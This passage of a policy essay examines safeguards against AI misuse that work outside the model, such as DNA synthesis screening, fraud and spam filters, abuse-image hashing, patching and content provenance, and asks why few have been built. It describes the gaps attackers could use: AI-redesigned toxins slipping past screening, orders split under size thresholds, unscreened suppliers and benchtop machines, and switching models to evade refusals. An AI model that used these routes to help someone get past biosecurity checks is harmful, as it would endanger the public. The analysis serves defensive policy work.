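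When an order arrives, software compares stretches of the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins. A close match alone doesn't justify an alarm, since dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes. The UK's guidance therefore uses a narrower test, described in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A sequence is of concern if it contributes to disease or toxicity and its best match is an organism or toxin that the UK regulates, unless the same sequence also occurs in something unregulated.

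Under the UK guidance, the supplier also verifies the customer's identity for every order and asks for updated information every 18 months. For some regulated organisms, the customer must prove they are legally allowed to have the sequence.

If the software flags an order, a specialist reviews the sequence and the customer together. A virology laboratory with a record of working on an organism may have an obvious reason to order one of its genes, so the supplier can fill the order. If the reason is unclear, the supplier asks for an explanation. It can refuse an order that still looks suspicious and report it to the authorities.

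None of these steps depends on whether the customer got the sequence from a closed chatbot, an altered open-weight model or a textbook.

### A test with proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software checks for similarity to known threats, and AI can make that check less reliable. Genes carry instructions for making proteins, and two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences differ a lot. An AI design tool might therefore produce a working version of a toxin that the software doesn't recognise.

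In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues sent AI-generated alternative sequences for ricin, a plant poison, to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

In a later, larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 hazardous proteins. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The four screening tools in the study caught the variants inconsistently and missed thousands.

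The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on updates. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that were most likely to keep working according to computer predictions. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous.

Missing 3% is less serious if suppliers report the orders they flag. Suppose someone orders ten variants and each has an independent 3% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. But the supplier will almost certainly flag at least one of the others, which gives it a reason to investigate the customer and hold the whole order. If suppliers refuse flagged orders without telling anyone, the person can keep trying.

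The updated screening tool can also catch similar designs from any AI model, including an open-weight one, whereas Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 protected only the service that ran it.

Both versions of the software still start from proteins already known to be harmful. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre considers it a significant future challenge to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that screening will have to consider what a sequence is likely to do, and in what context, as well as what it resembles. That would make screening less dependent on lists, but predicting a protein's function is harder than comparing sequences and would probably cause more false alarms.

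### Which rules bind suppliers

Large suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, and many follow the shared rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. As of December 2026, no law covering the whole of the US, the EU or the UK requires every supplier to screen orders.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
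| US | National policy issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| EU | Proposed regulation, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; the proposal would cover all suppliers |
| UK | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |

The US enforces its DNA screening policy through buyers who receive federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that a supplier needs government approval to sell to federally funded researchers. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for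 at least eight years. A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The verification is a real change because the 2024 rules that this policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). NIST will now also red-team suppliers and screening tools.

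The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. If federally funded customers spent as much on average as the others, the policy would directly cover 23% to 30% of worldwide purchases. The true share may be lower, because pharmaceutical companies are among the biggest buyers and much of their research is privately funded.

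The indirect effect could be larger, since a supplier that builds a screening system for its federally funded customers may use it for all customers. Mehta and Hopkins argue that binding rules for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy doesn't cover the whole US market, but two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to screen to private sales.

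The European proposal is broader than the US policy. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the proposal would also cover benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. But health ministers held their first policy debate on it only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

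The British government may turn its guidance into law. In February, a minister still described it as voluntary in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons that could require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

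Adoption is uneven elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without national guidance, though major Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has set out screening requirements since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it.

### Where dangerous orders could still get through

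A supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit of those that do, just as one unguarded chatbot can undermine the safeguards on others. How much it undoes depends on whether an attacker can find it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Janika and Tessa of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio set goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

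An example shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. One who needs three dangerous orders from three suppliers has about a 98% chance of being caught at least once, if the results are independent. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them and avoid the check.

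Benchtop machines create another gap, because an attacker who owns one doesn't have to order DNA. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) observes that these machines can turn an AI-generated design into DNA without a gatekeeper. Under the new US policy, machines sold to federally funded researchers must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This puts the check inside the machine, so the check is secure only if the owner can't tamper with it.

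The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, warns that the many machines already in use could still be misused (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

The third gap is the 50-nucleotide threshold. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the same publication that someone could spread an order for short fragments among several suppliers. AI providers face the same problem when a user divides a task among chatbots.

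Lowering the threshold would help, but suppliers would have to review many more harmless orders. The shorter a fragment is, the more likely it is to match a dangerous gene by coincidence, or because harmless relatives share it. Suppliers could instead look for fragments that fit together. The 2024 US framework would have required this from October 2026 and lowered the threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But a May 2025 executive order paused the framework, as *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* notes, and the new policy replaced it in November 2026. One company can run such a search mainly by comparing its past orders, but a search across companies would require suppliers to share information about their customers.

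Screening also misses anyone who doesn't need to buy synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch, and describes screening as one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

### Email and payment filters

An email filter has weaker evidence than a DNA supplier because an honest invoice and a fraudulent one can read the same, so it relies heavily on signals other than the wording. The receiving mail service checks whether the sender was authorised to use the address, usually with a digital signature from the sender's domain. It also compares links with lists of malicious sites and may open attachments in an isolated environment to see what they do. Using AI to write a better phishing email doesn't give the attacker a trusted company's signing key.

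Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million unwanted messages still get through. The figure is also a poor measure of how well Gmail blocks carefully targeted attacks, because mass mailings make up most of the total and are much easier to recognise.

If the email does persuade someone to pay, the bank's software compares the payment with the customer's usual behaviour, taking into account the amount, the device and the account receiving the money. The bank can then delay the payment, ask the customer about it or block it.

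These checks work better when the criminal makes the payment than when the victim does. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported that banks stopped 67p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2024. Customers lost about £450 million that year in payments they made to fraudsters. When victims make a payment from their own phone and tell the bank it is genuine, the software loses much of the evidence it depends on. AI-written scams and cloned voices are most useful for this kind of fraud.

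### Matching images with known abuse material

A platform can look for child sexual abuse material by comparing each upload with a list of images that analysts have already identified, so it doesn't have to judge the uploader's intent.

The list contains hashes, strings of numbers calculated from the images, so platforms don't need copies of the images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises patterns of light and dark across the picture, so a resized or slightly edited copy gets a similar hash. The platform treats two images as a match if the difference between their hashes is below a set limit. A higher limit catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches.

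Matching works well because people repeatedly share the same files. Facebook examined the child exploitation material it reported to the US authorities' clearinghouse in October and November 2020. More than 90% was the same as, or visually similar to, material it had already reported, and copies of six videos accounted for over half.

Matching misses newly generated illegal images because they aren't on the list yet. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles such lists, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Once its analysts have added a video, platforms can block further copies without knowing which model made it. But people can keep generating new material, so the list will always be incomplete.

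Platforms can use classifiers to look for new abuse images, but classifiers make more mistakes than matching, and a false accusation can do serious harm. Neither method works where the platform can't see the files, as in end-to-end encrypted messages, unless the check runs on the user's device. Many people oppose on-device checks as surveillance.

Sexual images of adults usually come without evidence of consent. A service called StopNCII lets people create a hash of an intimate image on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms. This works for fakes as well as real photographs, but the victim has to know about the image and have a copy of it.

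### Fixing software before attackers reach it

A patch removes the flaw that an attack needs, so nobody has to recognise the attacker. But patching takes time, because someone has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Until then, an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw at one organisation.

AI has made the first step much faster. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. In two weeks the model found 22, of which Mozilla rated 14 high-severity. Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit the flaws. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it exploited only two, and only with some of the browser's usual protections removed.

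Those results favoured defenders, because the model was much better at finding flaws to fix than at exploiting them. That advantage may not have lasted, because the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is highly skilled at both finding and exploiting flaws.

Fixes also have to arrive before the attack. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, found that about 29% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were publicly listed. Even an organisation that installed every patch immediately could have been too late for those flaws. Finding such flaws early helps most, because defenders can then fix them before attackers learn of them.

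For other flaws, the delay is often in installing the patch. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Publishing a patch can increase the danger for organisations that wait to install it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

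Even Anthropic's shortened disclosure period of 30 days for serious flaws is a long time to leave a flaw open when some AI-assisted break-ins take only hours. But organisations delay patching partly because a badly tested patch can stop a hospital's or a factory's systems from working.

### Watermarks and signed records

Watermarks could help platforms and suppliers recognise AI-generated material. A watermarking system adds a hidden signal by slightly altering how a model generates text, an image or a protein design. The result looks normal to anyone without the right detector.

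Google DeepMind has tried this in biology with SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without degrading their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to make DNA suppliers more confident about the sequences they make. A supplier could look for the watermark of a design tool that has strong safeguards and examine unmarked sequences more closely.

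A watermark detector runs outside the model, but the protection still depends on the model because the generator has to add the watermark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person made the file. It doesn't show that the file is harmless either, since most material is harmless whether or not AI generated it.

A signed record of origin starts from the genuine file instead. A camera, for example, can calculate a hash of a photograph and sign it with a secret key, together with the time and device details. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the photograph, its hash no longer matches the record. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, which gives the viewer a history of the changes. Many companies use a common format called C2PA for these records.

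Signing authentic media depends less on the model because it requires nothing from the attacker's generator. A news agency can sign its photographs, and a fake from any model will lack the agency's valid signature. The same format can also carry a label from the generator that made an image, but that label depends on the model as much as a watermark does. An attacker can delete it or use a generator that never adds one.

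Most cameras and phones in use don't create signed records, and many websites remove them from uploaded pictures, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake. A valid signature also proves only who or what signed the file. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the resulting file would have a valid signature. The records are most useful to people who already know which signature to expect, such as an editor receiving pictures from the newspaper's own photographer.

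### What makes a good bottleneck

The cases differ in how easily an attacker can avoid the check and how clearly it can recognise harm.

| Check | Where the harm has to pass | Sign of harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | A supplier or a benchtop machine | Resemblance to a known dangerous gene | Unscreened suppliers, older machines, short fragments |
| Email filters | The victim's mail service | Forged sender, malicious link or attachment | Plausible messages with no link or attachment |
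| Payment checks | A bank | Unusual payment or recipient | Payments that victims make themselves |
| Image matching | A platform | Match with a known image | New images, encrypted messages |
| Patching | The flaw in the software | None needed | Unknown flaws, slow installation |

A check is easier to introduce and keep up to date when there are few suppliers. Wittmann and colleagues could improve screening for many customers by working with the makers of a few tools. Patching lacks this advantage at the last step, because millions of organisations and individuals have to install the fix.

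Having only a few suppliers helps little if the attacker doesn't need any of them. DNA synthesis is a good bottleneck because making long DNA takes specialised equipment and skill, but it becomes less effective as benchtop machines improve. Bank transfers are also hard for fraudsters to avoid, unless they persuade victims to pay in cryptocurrency or gift cards.

A check's false positive rate depends largely on the sign of harm it uses. A match with a known abuse image is strong evidence, but an unusual payment usually has an innocent explanation. Patching avoids false positives, and fixing a flaw burdens legitimate users only with the time it takes and the risk of disruption.

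Persuasion and advice often have none of these features. Suppose someone asks a model how to win an elderly relative's trust and talk them into changing their will. The person can follow the advice in private conversations, without buying anything or uploading a file. A lawyer might notice something odd when the relative signs the will, but only after the persuasion has worked. A stalker who gets advice on finding a former partner may leave no evidence until they arrive at that person's home.

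Large-scale persuasion is easier to detect because it needs many accounts. A platform can notice when thousands of accounts open together or post in coordination, even if every message is well written. One person's private conversation has no such pattern, so the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring may be the only safeguards before harm occurs, and the person can avoid both by changing models.

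### Who bears the cost

One objection to all these checks is that they move costs from AI developers to everyone else. A DNA supplier pays for software, specialists and eight years of records, and passes some of the cost on to researchers. Esvelt expects the US policy to create much more work for universities' biosafety officers. NIST received its new duties without enough money to carry them out, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the funding is assured. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

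The benefits can still justify the total cost. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis which found that DNA screening brings about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and it predicts a similar result in the US. It adds that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper. Estimates like this depend heavily on the assumed probability of a rare catastrophe. They also compare benefits and costs for society as a whole, so they can't settle whether the supplier, the customer, the taxpayer or the AI developer should pay.

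Much of the cost would exist without AI, because fraudsters, hackers and epidemics all predate it. The objection is strongest for the costs AI adds, such as updating screening software to catch AI-redesigned proteins or installing patches within days instead of weeks. Developers could pay for some of these. The Frontier Model Forum already says its members can share information and support defensive research. In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments", according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

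Making developers pay is harder when the attacker uses an open-weight model that many people have modified, or when nobody knows which model was used. A check that works without identifying the model also doesn't show the victim which developer to seek compensation from.

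## Why few model-independent safeguards have been built

Most checks outside the AI system are older than today's AI models. Banks, mail services and software companies built theirs to stop ordinary fraud and hacking, then adapted them. Safeguards designed specifically for AI misuse mostly protect one model or one application. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which many approaches to AI risk involve finding dangerous capabilities in a model, then changing how its developer builds or releases it.

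Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They don't measure this neglect, and they wrote the essay to announce STABL, a non-profit that will study resilience among other things. The essay suggests that resilience is neglected because many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics both concentrate on what the models can do. The company heads expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society, while the critics see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe.

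That may explain where attention goes, but a safeguard also needs data, money and someone with a reason to run it.

### Text is easier to get than records

Guardrails and red-teaming tools need only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. A small company can write a set of test prompts and try them on any chatbot the same day. Other safeguards depend on records that different parties hold, such as AI providers' usage logs, banks' payment records, and DNA suppliers' orders. Someone with a new way to spot one person's accounts at several AI companies can't test it unless those companies share customer data, which privacy and competition law make difficult.

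ROOST, a non-profit that develops free safety software, keeps a catalogue called *awesome-safety-tools*. Its largest category is red-teaming datasets, with 25 entries, most of which are collections of prompts that anyone can write. The catalogue also lists eight red-teaming tools. It leaves out commercial products, so it reflects what people share more than what they build, but it fits the idea that easy access to text encourages this kind of work.

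The data needed to build tools for finding child sexual abuse material is hard to get because possessing it is usually illegal. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that image matching has had little documentation and an opaque application process, and that classifiers for new images have often been prohibitively expensive. At the end of 2025, ROOST (2025) noted that some of the most urgently needed open-source tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable.

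Even so, the catalogue has 11 entries for image and video matching, several of them from Meta. With shared lists of hashes, platforms don't need to hold the images themselves. Divided control of the data makes a safeguard slower and more expensive to build, but people can overcome this if they want the safeguard enough.

Where a text filter ends up depends partly on who is willing to pay for it. Access to text doesn't explain why so many are built for chatbots, since a mail service can read an incoming email as easily as a chatbot company can read a prompt.

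### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a shared safeguard would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm, saving ten AI providers $1 million each and the public $90 million. No provider would spend $20 million to save $1 million, and if all ten split the cost, they would still lose $10 million in total. An industry body can stop its members from leaving the work to each other, but it can't make the safeguard profitable for them when most of the benefit goes to the public.

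If the providers were liable for a quarter of the public's losses, the safeguard would save them another $22.5 million and be worth building. But a victim would have to show which model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers should bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from beneficial uses, but they found no legal tool to enforce this.

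Customers similarly spend money to protect themselves. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists 457 vendors in 14 categories. Every category definition is about protecting an organisation's own AI agents, models, data, software or staff. For example, browser security products control what employees enter into chatbots, and runtime guardrails block jailbreaks and data theft. No category is for protecting the public from people who misuse somebody else's model.

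ActiveFence, founded in 2018, became known for helping online platforms find disinformation, fraud and child abuse material. According to the directory, it is now moving towards AI model security. The incentive explanation predicts a move in this direction, but a single company is weak evidence of a trend.

The directory is limited because Prompt Security, which chose the companies and wrote the categories, is itself a vendor in this market. It also set out to map AI security, so a company that sells fraud detection to banks or screening software to DNA suppliers would probably not appear. The directory is good evidence of what buyers of AI security want, but it can't show that nobody pays for checks outside that market.

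Some products in the directory protect against attackers regardless of which AI model the attackers use. A start-up called A Security runs automated attacks on its customers' systems, with human approval, and repairs the weaknesses it finds. Customers pay for this because they would be the victims of a real attack. Self-interest can therefore produce model-independent safeguards, so if incentives explain why few exist, the gaps should be mainly where attacks would harm someone other than the buyer.

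Incentives may also affect what developers look for. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer benefits more from finding a dangerous answer it can train away than from building the most powerful hacking system it can, because it may discover that its model is useful to hackers and have no way to prevent that. If developers avoided this work, outside defenders would lose an early warning. Developers have done better than this argument suggests. Anthropic, for example, tested how well its own model could exploit flaws in Firefox and published the results.

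### Clear accountability

Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted because it would be convenient if it were true. Companies could decide with confidence whether a model was safe to release. Researchers could treat misuse as a technical problem. A developer would be liable only if its model's safety guarantee failed.

Responsibility is harder to assign when defences are spread across several organisations. If an employee pays a fraudulent invoice that a chatbot wrote, the loss could be the fault of the developer, the mail service, the employer or the bank, and each can blame the others. This is a plausible reason for regulators and companies to prefer safeguards at the model, but Narayanan and Kapoor infer it from people's interests and don't test it.

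Other industries have divided responsibility successfully. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, an essay by a security professional who wants more safety specialists outside AI laboratories, gives several examples. In 2011 US regulators told banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they use, including those built by vendors. Airlines and maintenance companies must have their own safety-management systems, even though they didn't design the aircraft. Hospitals report problems with medical devices, which helps manufacturers find faults that tests missed.

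These examples weaken the claim that accountability has to rest with the maker. But banks, airlines and hospitals operate the products themselves, so a regulator can hold them responsible for that use. A DNA supplier, by contrast, may have no connection with the model that helped design a customer's sequence. The rule for banks also came after the financial crisis, which suggests that regulators may divide responsibility only when a serious failure forces them to.

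### Laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53 was the first US law specifically about frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and that it would take effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law places no comparable duties on banks, DNA suppliers or mail services.

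Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much misuse. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can count. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs would probably fall outside that part of the definition.

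Another clause in the Californian rule strengthens the focus on individual models. It lets a developer disregard information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. If the only other source of some dangerous advice is a rival's chatbot, the developer still has to count the risk. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, gives a lower score when another AI model already offers the same help. The Californian rule prevents developers from using each other's models as an excuse, but it can also require them to block something that people can easily get elsewhere.

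The European Union's rules for the most advanced models are similarly narrow. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns providers of models with systemic risk, not AI systems. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, there are few such providers. The code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are binding.

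When signatories assess the risks of their own models, the code does require them to gather "model-independent information", including past incidents and the capabilities of other models on the market. It also encourages them to cooperate with companies that modify their models or build on them. A developer could learn that a bank or a DNA supplier needs a safeguard, but the code gives the developer no power to install one.

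AI companies' voluntary commitments in the US, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence signed on 29 September 2026, follow the same pattern. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Both measures concern how the companies manage their own work.

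However, some laws bind parties other than AI developers. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* points out that under the EU's AI Act, an organisation using AI for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan, must monitor the system, keep logs and have competent people oversee it. This duty mainly protects people from the organisation's own AI. The new US policy on DNA screening binds federally funded buyers, and British banks must reimburse many fraud victims. Counting only laws with "AI" in the title would therefore exaggerate how much the law focuses on developers.

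These laws also came too late to explain why companies started with safeguards at the model. SB 53 acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and developers were filtering prompts and red-teaming models years before it took effect. The laws can, however, help keep money and staff on those safeguards.

### Proving that a rare disaster didn't happen

A company can test a guardrail on a thousand harmful prompts and measure its success rate the same day, but it is much harder to show that a safeguard has prevented a rare attack.

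Suppose there is a 2% chance of a biological attack each year, and a new safeguard is meant to halve it. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.98^10, or about 82%, if the safeguard doesn't work, and 0.99^10, or about 90%, if it does. Ten years without an attack are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with a working safeguard, and someone who was 50% sure at the start that it worked would be about 53% sure after seeing them.

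Nobody can count the attacks a safeguard has prevented, so spending on it is hard to justify and its budget is easy to cut after several quiet years. Safeguards at the model, such as chatbots' refusals to help with biological attacks, have the same problem, but companies have still spent heavily on them. Guardrails do have a convenient substitute measure, the share of test prompts they block.

Checks outside the model can also be evaluated with substitute measures. Researchers can send test sequences to DNA suppliers, as the government's verifiers now plan to do, and banks can count fraud losses every year. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a weak explanation for why few safeguards exist against common crimes. It is a stronger explanation for catastrophic harms, especially when a realistic test would be dangerous or illegal.

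Child safety tools are a mixed case because abuse is common but much of it is hidden. ROOST warns that reports of abuse may rise simply because more platforms get better tools. It also describes a "tragedy of first movers," in which legal limits and the difficulty of testing discourage companies from being the first to publish how well their classifiers work. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published a detailed account of its new classifier, including weaker results on images of the youngest children.

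California may provide more data from 2027, when it must start publishing an annual summary of critical AI safety incidents. But most qualifying events involve death, injury or enormous damage, so the summaries will contain little about attacks that a safeguard stopped early.

### Shared tools that donors paid for

ROOST is a useful test of these explanations because it set out to solve the funding problem. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million from technology companies and foundations. In *Launching ROOST*, François describes the foundations as addressing "a market failure around safety technology". Companies had been building similar tools separately. The social network Bluesky said that matching established platforms' protection takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars".

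In July 2025 ROOST used donations to buy the technology of Cove, a start-up that sold software for reviewing harmful content. ROOST spent months rebuilding the product so that organisations could run it themselves (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). It released the first version of the rebuilt software, Coop, in February 2026. Coop brings together flagged uploads, reviewers' decisions and reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation material.

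OpenAI connected its new classifier for child abuse images to Coop in November. Approved organisations can use it for free. As with a text guard, the protection is model-independent if a social network runs the classifier on uploads, but not if an image-generation company runs it on its own output.

According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), a messaging platform pays $260 a month for Coop, 60% less than the alternatives would cost, and in two weeks it found 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. This suggests that a small company will run a safeguard once someone else has paid to develop it. However, ROOST has an interest in publicising success stories, and one platform's results don't show whether abuse has declined overall.

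$28 million is small compared with private investment in AI security. Prompt Security's directory lists $60 million in funding for Act Security, a single start-up that limits what staff and AI agents can reach in a customer's cloud systems. Investors can expect a return from Act Security because its customers are paying for their own protection.

Child safety was also an unusually favourable place to start. Child sexual abuse images are illegal in most countries, companies broadly agree on removing them, and a central body already receives reports. Competitors also cooperate readily. At the event described in Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), companies sent senior engineers to help others install and improve shared tools. Companies find it much harder to agree on cyber misuse, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

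Some newer shared work returns to guardrails. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) announced a partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to develop open tools that protect young people who use chatbots.

Governments pay for some research that companies have little reason to fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that this gap is growing fast, and offers academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000. It names three priorities for research on misuse and attacks. Two cover protecting AI systems that well-meaning organisations run. The third covers the misuse of open-weight models, and could include research on making society more resilient.

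Even a public body that recognises the problem therefore directs much of this research at the models. The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million from the state and companies, is a much larger exception. Its funding suggests that money for defences outside the models is easier to raise when officials can present the threat as a matter of national security.

### The case that little is missing

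A rival explanation is that companies are right to put their safeguards in the model, because blocking misuse there costs less than defending every target. Cullen O'Keefe's view that some safeguards belong in the model fits this explanation. So does Scale AI's test of cyber misuse, in which two closed models almost never gave harmful help.

The leading open-weight model in that test gave such help far more often. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that model-level safeguards are neither mandatory nor failsafe, and that some developers leave them out to preserve the model's quality. The low cost of blocking misuse at the source is therefore a good reason for the developer of the most capable model to invest in its own safeguards, but it does not justify society relying on those safeguards alone.

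A second, more persuasive version of the rival explanation is that model-independent safeguards may already be common under other names, such as spam filtering and fraud detection. ROOST's catalogue includes SpamAssassin, a long-established spam filter, and Marble, a tool that helps financial companies detect fraud. A separate filter for AI-written phishing would largely duplicate SpamAssassin.

On this view, people should ask how much risk AI adds after accounting for existing defences. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in a study of this question for open models, which found that the models added little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The finding about software is now out of date, because models have become far better at finding and exploiting flaws. The comparison still shows that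 older defences cover some harms better than others.

Many useful measures will also never be labeled as AI safeguards, so a count of those safeguards would miss them. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of better ventilation in buildings, which is worth having because of existing viruses and would also help against an engineered one.

Older defences need more work as AI improves, though, and someone has to pay for it, so incentives still matter even if no new kind of safeguard is needed. These defences also do little about persuasion in private conversations.

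### Which explanations fit the cases

If incentives matter most, outside checks should be strongest where the organisation paying for them also avoids the loss. They should instead be strongest where one organisation has all the data it needs if divided control of data matters more.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Who mainly benefits | Does one party hold the evidence? | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
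| Email filtering | The mail service | Its own customers | Yes | In routine use for decades |
| Payment checks | The bank | The bank and its customers | Mostly | Routine, but weak when victims pay willingly |
| Abuse image matching | The platform | Children, who are often not its users | No, it needs a shared list | Common at large companies, patchy elsewhere |
| DNA screening | The supplier | The public | For single orders, but not for split ones | Voluntary at many suppliers, with few binding rules |
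| Misuse monitoring across AI companies | Nobody yet | The public | No | Limited exchanges of threat information |

Divided data and the lack of a direct return fit these cases well as explanations, especially together. Email filtering, which faces neither problem, is the most established of these safeguards. Monitoring across AI companies barely exists, and it faces both. Of the cases in between, DNA screening is the most informative. A supplier can check an ordinary order using its own records, so divided data can't explain why some suppliers don't screen. They are more likely deterred by the cost and the lack of a direct return.

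Companies sometimes adopt safeguards even when most of the benefit goes to the public. Large DNA suppliers, for example, began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s. They may have wanted to protect their reputations or avoid stricter rules. Both motives are stronger for large, well-known suppliers than for obscure ones, which would help explain why voluntary screening left gaps.

The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. The law reinforces the focus on developers but came too late to have caused it. Accountability probably contributes, though the support for this is mostly an argument about motives. Difficulty of measurement matters for rare catastrophes but much less for fraud. Older defences provide much of the protection against fraud and some of the protection against hacking, as the rival explanation holds, so the shortage is smaller than a list of AI products suggests.

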